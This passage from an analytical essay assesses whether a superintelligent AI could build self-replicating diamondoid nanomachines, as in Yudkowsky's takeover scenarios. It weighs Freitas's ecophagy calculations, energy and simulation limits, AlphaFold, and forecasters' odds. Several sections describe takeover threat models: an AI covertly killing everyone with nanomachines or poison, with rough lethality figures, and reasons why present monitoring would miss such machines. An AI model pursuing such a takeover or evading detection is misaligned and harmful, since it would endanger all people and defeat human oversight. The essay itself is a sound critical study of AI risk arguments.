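Drexler's calculations are also for a factory supplied with ingredients, whereas the diamondoid bacteria have to find their own outdoors. *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (Freitas, 2000) examines what this would involve. ("Ecophagy" here means the consumption of the environment by self-copying machines.) One published design for a device that makes fine movements is about 91% carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen by weight. A gear is only 30% these elements and more than half silicon, which is present in air only as dust. Freitas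 thought that building replicators almost entirely from the four common elements would be very difficult, though possible in theory.

Sunlight would also damage them. Freitas calculated that the smallest airborne replicator able to make enough copies of itself would need a graphite shield about 215 nanometres thick around a core with a radius of 59 nanometres, so the shield would make up about 99% of its mass. This doesn't prove that such machines are impossible, but *Nanosystems* could be right about factories without establishing a lower bound for the diamondoid bacteria.

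### Energy from sunlight and air

Energy might seem to rule the scenario out, because carbon dioxide is a poor fuel. The carbon in it has already burned, so a machine that builds diamond from it has to put that energy back, which takes about 390 kilojoules per mole (6 × 10²³ molecules). The atmosphere holds roughly 7 × 10¹⁶ moles of carbon dioxide, and about 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight reach the Earth. Converting all of it would therefore take

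7 × 10¹⁶ mol × 390,000 J/mol ≈ 2.7 × 10²² J

2.7 × 10²² J ÷ 10¹⁷ W ≈ 2.7 × 10⁵ s

or about three days of all the Earth's sunlight. Real machines would catch only some of the light and waste much of what they caught, so they would be far slower.

One forum commenter used the same figures for energy per mole and sunlight but concluded that converting even 1% of the atmosphere's carbon dioxide would take thousands of years. The commenter had assumed 10²⁰ moles of carbon dioxide, which is more than a thousand times too many and close to the total for all gases in the atmosphere. Even with that figure, the calculation gives about twelve years to convert all of it.

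In a more realistic estimate, Freitas allows 100 megajoules for each kilogram of machinery, about three times the theoretical requirement for diamond, and assumes that the machines convert a tenth of the light they absorb. A swarm that began with one machine and doubled about every 46 minutes would be dense enough to block out the Sun in two days. After that the machines would shade each other, growth would stop being exponential, and consuming the remaining carbon would take another 72 days. The two-day figure ignores the time to spread. At average wind speeds, machines released at a single site would take about a month to cover the globe, and those released at a hundred sites about three days.

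An attacker would need only a tiny part of the atmosphere's carbon. Freitas calculates that 5 trillion machines, weighing about 42 grams in total, could kill a person in one second by drilling through tissue. Enough machines to kill everyone on Earth would weigh about 340,000 tonnes. By his energy estimate, building them would take less energy than the sunlight that reaches Earth in half a second.

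This counts against the idea that energy makes the scenario impossible, but it also shows a problem with hiding the machines in the blood. Five trillion machines is roughly one for every five red blood cells, so anyone looking at a blood sample under a microscope would see them. A milligram of machines would be easier to hide but would take about 60 years to kill by drilling, so they would have to carry a poison instead. That part of the story isn't absurd, since less than a microgram of botulinum toxin can kill an adult.

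Freitas concluded that vigilant monitoring could give early detection of every kind of attack he examined. His most obvious warning sign, a 1% dimming of sunlight, would not appear in this case, because 340,000 tonnes is less than a thousandth of the mass needed to block the Sun. Ordinary dust would also outnumber the machines if they were spread evenly through the air. Instruments that could tell the machines from dust might find them, if someone had already installed such instruments. Freitas also assumed that the defenders have nanotechnology as good as the attackers', but in Yudkowsky's story only the AI has nanotechnology. The difficult part of the scenario is therefore making the first machine that can copy itself outdoors. If an AI managed that, neither a shortage of energy nor present-day monitoring would be likely to stop it.

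### Does the case for AI risk need nanotechnology?

Yudkowsky says that his argument for AI takeover doesn't depend on nanotechnology, which he introduces in *AGI Ruin* as "the concrete example I usually use". His broader claim is that a sufficiently capable AI with some influence on the world could make itself independent of human infrastructure and overpower us. He and Soares compare this to playing against Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any human, where you can predict that you will lose without being able to predict its moves. They write in *Resources for Part II* that their story about Sable "isn't a prediction", and SuperSummary reports that they predict only the ending.

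Several readers have replied that one popular version of the danger, in which everyone dies without warning, does depend on nanotechnology. This seems right. In *AGI Ruin*, nanomachines are both a weapon and a replacement for human industry. An AI might be able to kill people with an engineered virus, but it would still need power stations, chip factories and people to run them. If it killed everyone at once, it would soon shut down too. Self-replicating machines would remove this dependence by building whatever the AI needed from air and sunlight.

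The 2025 story describes what an AI might do without nanotechnology. Sable keeps part of the workforce alive and replaces it with robots over several years, and people have many chances in that time to notice that something is wrong. So if nanotechnology is infeasible, AI could still be extremely dangerous, but people would have more time to notice and respond. This matters for policy because plans that rely on detecting an attack would not work against an instant one.

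Yudkowsky also uses nanotechnology to show how powerful an AI must be to stop others from building a dangerous one. He argues in *AGI Ruin* that whoever first builds a safe advanced AI will have to use it for this purpose. His usual example is an AI that sends out nanomachines to burn all the world's GPUs, the chips used to train AI. He doesn't recommend this, and calls it a mild overestimate of the power required. He argues that an AI strong enough to stop its rivals would also be strong enough to kill us if its goals were wrong. That could be true without nanotechnology, though he would need another example of a task that requires a similarly powerful AI.

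The forum post *For FAI* compares building molecular nanotechnology to making any Lego structure you like by shaking a bin of bricks while blindfolded. Its writer suspects that people mention nanotechnology in discussions of AI to make the future sound more plausible by adding "burdensome details". Yudkowsky has used this term for details that make a story more vivid but less likely, since all of them have to be true. Someone who finds the nanomachines ridiculous may also dismiss the rest of the argument, as at least one prominent critic has done.

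Two forum commenters disagreed about how much confidence in a general claim should fall when an example offered for it fails. They used MacGyver, the television hero who escapes from trouble by improvising gadgets. Suppose Alice warns that MacGyver will sink our ship, perhaps by blowing up the boiler, and Bob shows that the boiler can't explode. One commenter said this shouldn't measurably change the odds of sinking, because the boiler was only an illustration. The other said that if Alice had offered her ten clearest methods and all had failed, we would certainly worry less, so one failure should make us worry a little less.

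The second commenter is right about the direction of the change, but its size depends on the other methods available. Suppose there is a 50% chance that nanotechnology would let an AI take over, and an independent 80% chance that some other method would. The chance that at least one would work is 90%, and it falls only to 80% without nanotechnology. If the chance for other methods is only 20%, the total falls from 60% to 20%. The drop would be larger if nanotechnology failed for a reason that also made the other methods less likely to work, such as a need for long and conspicuous experiments.

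The comparison with Stockfish doesn't settle the matter either, because we are sure Stockfish will win only after seeing it beat strong players in many games under fixed rules. Nobody has watched a superintelligence compete with a civilisation, so the prediction that it would win has to rest more on hypothetical plans, and is somewhat weaker if one of those plans wouldn't work.

### The 1999 forecast

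In 1999 Yudkowsky guessed that nanotechnology would arrive "no later than 2010". He noted that in 1995 Drexler had given a rough date of 2015, and he suspected that progress had sped up since then.

Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher (not the author of the 1990 critique), discussed this forecast in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022). He treats it as an early and clear failure in a mixed record of predictions about dangerous technology, and argues that people should therefore defer less to Yudkowsky's estimates of AI risk. He acknowledges that Yudkowsky was only about 20 at the time. The physicist who reviewed mechanosynthesis also cites the forecast, as an example of over-optimism among advocates of nanotechnology.

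The 2007 essay is about what physics permits and gives no dates, so Yudkowsky's mistaken forecast doesn't refute it. The forecast is more relevant to the claims that someone could get from existing laboratories to nanomachines, and do it quickly. Yudkowsky had believed for years that the machines were possible, but he still badly underestimated how long they would take to build. In the later stories he again expects the work to go quickly, this time because a superintelligence would be doing it instead of human engineers.

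## Whether a superintelligence could do without experiments

Yudkowsky's 2006 scenario gives the AI about a week to get from made-to-order proteins to molecular nanotechnology. If each delivery takes 72 hours, that leaves time for two rounds of experiment. The AI would therefore need one-shot design (designing a working device by reasoning and calculation alone) or something very close to it. Engineers already do this with familiar parts. For example, an experienced engineer can design a circuit board around standard chips and expect it to work the first time. Molecular machines have no standard parts yet, and people disagree about whether enough intelligence could make up for the lack of them.

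### "That Alien Message"

Yudkowsky's best-known argument for the power of pure thought is a short story, *That Alien Message* (2008). In a world where the average IQ is 140, stars begin to flicker, one each second, in a pattern aimed at Earth. After about seven weeks people have received 4.2 million bits, which form a single picture, and further pictures follow at ten-year intervals. By the fifth picture, physicists understand the laws of the five-dimensional world it shows well enough to have predicted it almost exactly. The senders are slow and fairly unintelligent aliens running our universe as a simulation. Humans persuade them to provide internet access, solve their equivalent of protein folding, and get an unwitting accomplice to mix vials that arrive in the post. This takes three days for the aliens and half a billion years for the humans.

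Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein used evidence very inefficiently. One bit of data can be expected to rule out at most half of the remaining possibilities, but at that rate ten ideal bits could single out one theory from about a thousand. He concludes that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would have thought of general relativity, at least as a hypothesis, by the third frame.

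titotal, the pseudonymous computational physicist who reviewed mechanosynthesis in 2023, called this passage wrong or at least misleading. Newton's theory explains the apple's motion just as well and is simpler, so the frames give no reason to consider Einstein's. A defender of Yudkowsky answered that they contain other clues, such as the colours of sunlit objects, which Newton's physics can't explain. The point hardly matters for nanotechnology, because an AI with internet access could look up the laws of physics, as titotal later noted. It would still have to calculate what they imply for a particular machine.

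The story doesn't help much with this question, because it gives the humans almost unlimited time to think. They spend about a century on the aliens' protein problem, which is a twentieth of a second for the aliens. A real AI would be limited to computers that people had already built. The humans also rely on experiments. They read the aliens' physics papers, learn more from the results than the aliens had, and send orders to the aliens' laboratories. So the story mainly supports the more modest claim that existing experiments contain far more information than people have extracted from them. AlphaFold is the best real evidence for this.

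### What AlphaFold did

Simulating how a chain of amino acids folds into a working protein takes an enormous amount of computation. The program has to move the atoms forward about a femtosecond at a time, and a protein can take milliseconds to fold, so one simulation needs about 10¹² steps. At a second per step, it would run for more than 30,000 years. Yudkowsky recalls people telling him in 2008 that not even a superintelligence could solve the problem. He considered it the hardest part of his scenario, and argued only that an AI could choose proteins whose folding was unusually easy to predict.

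AlphaFold 2, which Google DeepMind unveiled in 2020, predicts the shapes of natural proteins without simulating the folding. Given a protein's sequence, it looks up related sequences from other species. If two positions in the chain tend to mutate together, they probably touch in the folded protein, because a change in one requires a matching change in the other. A neural network combines these clues with patterns it learned in training to predict each atom's position and estimate how accurate the prediction is. For many proteins, the result is about as accurate as a measurement.

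Yudkowsky used this example against Dankrad Feist, a researcher on the cryptocurrency Ethereum. Feist had argued in *Making Nanobots isn't a one-shot process, even for an artificial superintelligance* (2023) that an AI would need well-equipped laboratories and repeated tests. According to Yudkowsky, the same style of reasoning would have led Feist in 2008 to dismiss AlphaFold as wishful thinking. This is a good point against anyone who judges how hard a problem is by how much computation one method needs, since the difficulty of following every atom was not a measure of how hard it was to predict a protein's final shape.

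But AlphaFold learned from experiments. Its training data included about 170,000 protein structures that biologists had measured over several decades and placed in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank. Transformer's *Why AI won't cure cancer anytime soon* describes AI developers as in effect mining structural biologists for training data. According to Dubach's *Do Not Disturb My Circles* (2026), training took 11 days on 128 of Google's AI chips and cost less than $1 million. Measuring a structure costs roughly $100,000 on average, so the experiments behind AlphaFold cost something like $17 billion. Nobody has a comparable archive of diamondoid gears, or of the reactions that would build them.

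### From predicting proteins to designing them

Predicting a natural protein's shape also differs from designing a new machine. Evolution has already selected natural proteins for folding reliably, and AlphaFold can compare most of them with related proteins. A designer starts with a job, such as gripping a certain molecule, and has to find a shape that does the job and a sequence that folds into that shape. A roughly correct shape may not be enough, since an enzyme can fail when a few atoms are a tenth of a nanometre out of place. One of Feist's readers added that AlphaFold 2 is still unreliable for some proteins, especially those with long loops, and that its errors would accumulate in a design with many parts.

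However, designers have a large advantage because they can avoid the hard cases. AlphaFold has to predict the structure of whatever protein a biologist is interested in, but an AI building a machine needs only one protein that works and can pick the most predictable candidate.

Recent work on enzymes supports Yudkowsky here. Earlier computer-designed enzymes were usually weak catalysts until experimenters improved them through many rounds of mutation and testing. In 2025 a team led from the Weizmann Institute in Israel designed enzymes for a reaction called Kemp elimination without those rounds. The best was about a hundred times as efficient as previous computer designs. This comes close to one-shot design, although the team assembled the enzymes from fragments of natural proteins and had to make dozens of candidates to find a few good ones.

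The first stage of Yudkowsky's scenario, in which an AI designs useful proteins, is therefore much easier to believe than it was in 2006. The later stages are harder to believe because the proteins have to build something stiffer, out of materials for which biology provides no examples.

### The cost of simulation

Without measured examples, the AI would have to calculate how its machines behave. Feist agrees that physicists know all the laws that matter for this, but doubts that anyone could apply them to a whole nanomachine. A commenter on LessWrong, a forum associated with Yudkowsky, runs a company that is trying to develop molecular nanotechnology. The commenter said that simulating its reactions properly takes methods in which the amount of computation grows as the seventh power of the system's size, so doubling the size multiplies the computation by 2⁷, or 128. With density functional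 theory, the computation typically grows as the third power, so doubling the size multiplies it by only 8.

Suppose both kinds of calculation take an hour for 20 atoms. For 200 atoms, the third-power method would take 1,000 hours, or about six weeks, and the seventh-power method would take 10 million hours, or more than 1,100 years.

With a million times as much computing power, the third-power method could handle systems only 100 times larger, and the seventh-power method only about seven times larger. A superintelligence would therefore gain far more by inventing a better method than by acquiring more hardware.

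The commenter exaggerated the difficulty by saying that seventh-power methods can't handle anything bigger than helium and that nobody writes programs for them. Chemists have used the standard one, CCSD(T), for decades and routinely apply it to molecules with a dozen atoms or more. In 2013 a group applied a version of it to crambin, a small protein with 644 atoms, by treating distant pairs of electrons more roughly.

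The other mistake was to say that density functional theory ignores exchange and correlation, the quantum effects that make up most of the unknown term X in its energy formula. The theory includes them, and practical calculations approximate them. The commenter was partly right, because the most common approximations miss the long-range part of van der Waals attraction, which matters a great deal in a molecular bearing. Chemists have corrections for this, but those are approximate too.

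### Learning from calculations instead of measurements

These errors affect the commenter's main argument, which was about data. A fast model has to learn from correct answers. The commenter thought accurate calculations were too slow to provide those answers, so they would have to come from years of laboratory work on the materials in question. Without that work, an AI could invent any number of models that fitted the published results but couldn't tell which was right about diamond tools. Some of the published results would also be wrong. The commenter also reported that simulations of diamond mechanosynthesis that used little computing power had made very precise predictions that failed in the laboratory.

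If accurate methods can handle dozens of atoms, though, they can supply many of the correct answers themselves. One of Feist's readers had already suggested checking fast methods against slower, more accurate ones, and researchers have since done this on a large scale. In 2025 Microsoft introduced Skala, a neural network that replaces the human-designed formula for X. Microsoft trained it mainly on many highly accurate calculations, and its typical error for small molecules is about 0.04 eV, enough to change a predicted reaction rate about fivefold. In the same year Meta released more than 100 million density functional calculations for training machine-learned force fields, which are fast models of the forces between atoms and which reproduce the errors in their training data.

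So the claim that only a laboratory can provide training data is too strong. It is more convincing for the reactions a nanofactory needs. Skala was trained mostly on small, ordinary molecules, whereas a tool placing carbon on diamond has to stretch and break bonds beside a solid surface. CCSD(T) itself becomes unreliable when bonds are half broken, and the methods that handle them better need even more computing power. The company's head welcomed machine-learned force fields as a great help to experimenters, but said that one that was right 90% of the time would still not be good enough for one-shot design.

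The reader who suggested checking methods that need little computing against ones that need more also thought that the AI wouldn't have to simulate a whole machine in detail. It could study each basic part closely and then use a simpler model of the part in larger designs, as engineers do with transistors. The company's head agreed that models that need little computing work well for large, stiff, slow-moving parts. Designers can also leave generous margins so that a machine works even if some details are unpredictable, just as a tap delivers water even though the flow in the pipe is turbulent.

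A reader who made a similar argument quoted Drexler's later book *Radical Abundance*. Drexler points out there that engineers find the strength of a grade of steel by pulling on a sample until it breaks, not by calculating it, and then use the result to design bridges. The passage shows how much people can design with incomplete knowledge, but it supports Feist at least as much, because the engineers had first tested the steel. Transistor designers also rely on measurements of real transistors.

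The company's head also argued that eighty years of research had failed to find a shortcut for these calculations. That is weaker evidence now than it was in 2023, because AI systems have recently solved famous mathematical problems that people had failed to solve for decades, and finding faster methods for quantum chemistry is partly a mathematical problem. Success in mathematics is a good reason to expect better simulation methods, but a much weaker reason to expect an untested machine to work. A computer can check a proof completely, whereas a program that checks the design of a nanomachine has to use approximations and may share the designer's mistakes.

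### The odds people gave

One LessWrong commenter imagined a team of 10,000 of the best scientists and engineers, with perfect memories, a billion years to think and 10³⁰ computer operations, but no way to run useful experiments. The commenter gave them about a 40% chance of designing nanotechnology that worked first time. The head of the nanotechnology company gave them no chance, and compared the task to guessing how many fingers someone is holding up behind their back. This comparison is unfair, because the team knows the laws that govern the atoms but has no relevant information about the fingers. The computing allowance is generous, however, since a supercomputer performing 10¹⁸ operations a second would need more than 30,000 years to use it up.

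Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, gave odds in the comments on titotal's review of mechanosynthesis, *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots* (2023). He put the chance that a diamondoid nanofactory is possible in principle at about 80%, rising to 95% if it could use any material. He guessed a 50% chance that some very powerful nanofactory would actually appear, but only about 5% that it would be diamondoid. titotal gave diamondoid nanofactories a 0–10% chance of being possible. titotal was more than 95% confident that something self-replicating and more impressive than bacteria is possible if any material is allowed, but didn't know how much more impressive.

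They disagreed more about whether a diamondoid nanofactory is possible than about whether anyone will build one. If the chance that one is possible is at most 10%, the chance that one will be built is also at most 10%, and Kokotajlo put the latter at 5%. He reasoned that even if diamond is the best material in theory, something good enough would probably take far less research.

Kokotajlo cheerfully admitted that he had made up his 50%, and said that as far as he could tell titotal's numbers were no better. But he did propose a way to think about the problem. Nobody knows how much more research a nanofactory would take than people have already done, so one should spread the probability over many powers of ten. As an example, he gave the first tenfold increase a 5% chance of being enough, the next increase 5% of what remained, and so on. The chance of success after n tenfold increases is then

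1 − 0.95ⁿ

which reaches 50% only after about 14 of them, or a hundred trillion times as much research. If each increase had a 20% chance instead, three would nearly be enough. The method is sensible, but the answer depends almost entirely on a number that nobody has a good way to choose.

### Running the experiments quickly

Kokotajlo was asking what a million superintelligences could do in a few years, and he expected them to run experiments rather than rely on one-shot design. titotal objected that experiments would go at a human pace as long as people ran them, and that building an automated laboratory would probably require people and take more than a few years. Kokotajlo replied that people would only act as the AIs' hands. He thought that with an obedient nation's help, the AIs might build a specialised automated laboratory in less than a year, or in a couple of years.

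This middle position has support from both sides. Yudkowsky and Soares have their fictional AI run many small experiments in parallel. The Nanofactory Collaboration, which did mostly theoretical work, invited other researchers to help solve the remaining problems through theory and, in some cases, experiment.

The time such a project takes depends mainly on how many rounds of experiment it needs and how long each round lasts. A hundred rounds would take more than eight years at one a month, but just over three months at one a day. An AI could reduce the number of rounds by trying many designs at once. If each of 1,000 designs had an independent 1% chance of working, at least one would almost certainly work. Feist doubted that even 10,000 parallel attempts would be enough, because the AI would lack the data to get any of them right. And if the attempts all relied on the same faulty model,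 their chances of working wouldn't be independent.

Automated laboratories already work this way in some fields. In early 2026 OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that OpenAI's GPT-5 had designed more than 36,000 reaction mixtures for making a protein outside living cells. Ginkgo's automated laboratory tested them in six rounds, and the cost of making the protein fell by 40%. Earlier, in 2023, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, California, reported making 41 new materials in 17 days, but outside chemists who re-examined the data concluded that none of them was new. The laboratory's software had misinterpreted many of the measurements.

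Such laboratories use standard equipment to handle liquids and powders, which would suit the protein stage of Yudkowsky's scenario. Mechanosynthesis on diamond needs a very good vacuum and a probe that can work with single atoms. Moriarty has suggested that machine learning could take over the slow job of getting a microscope's tip into good condition, which was a large part of why the Nottingham group failed. An AI would still need access to the microscope, and the head of the nanotechnology company said that no outside laboratory was ready to do the relevant experiments without years of preparation. An AI working in secret would find such access much harder to arrange than an order for proteins.
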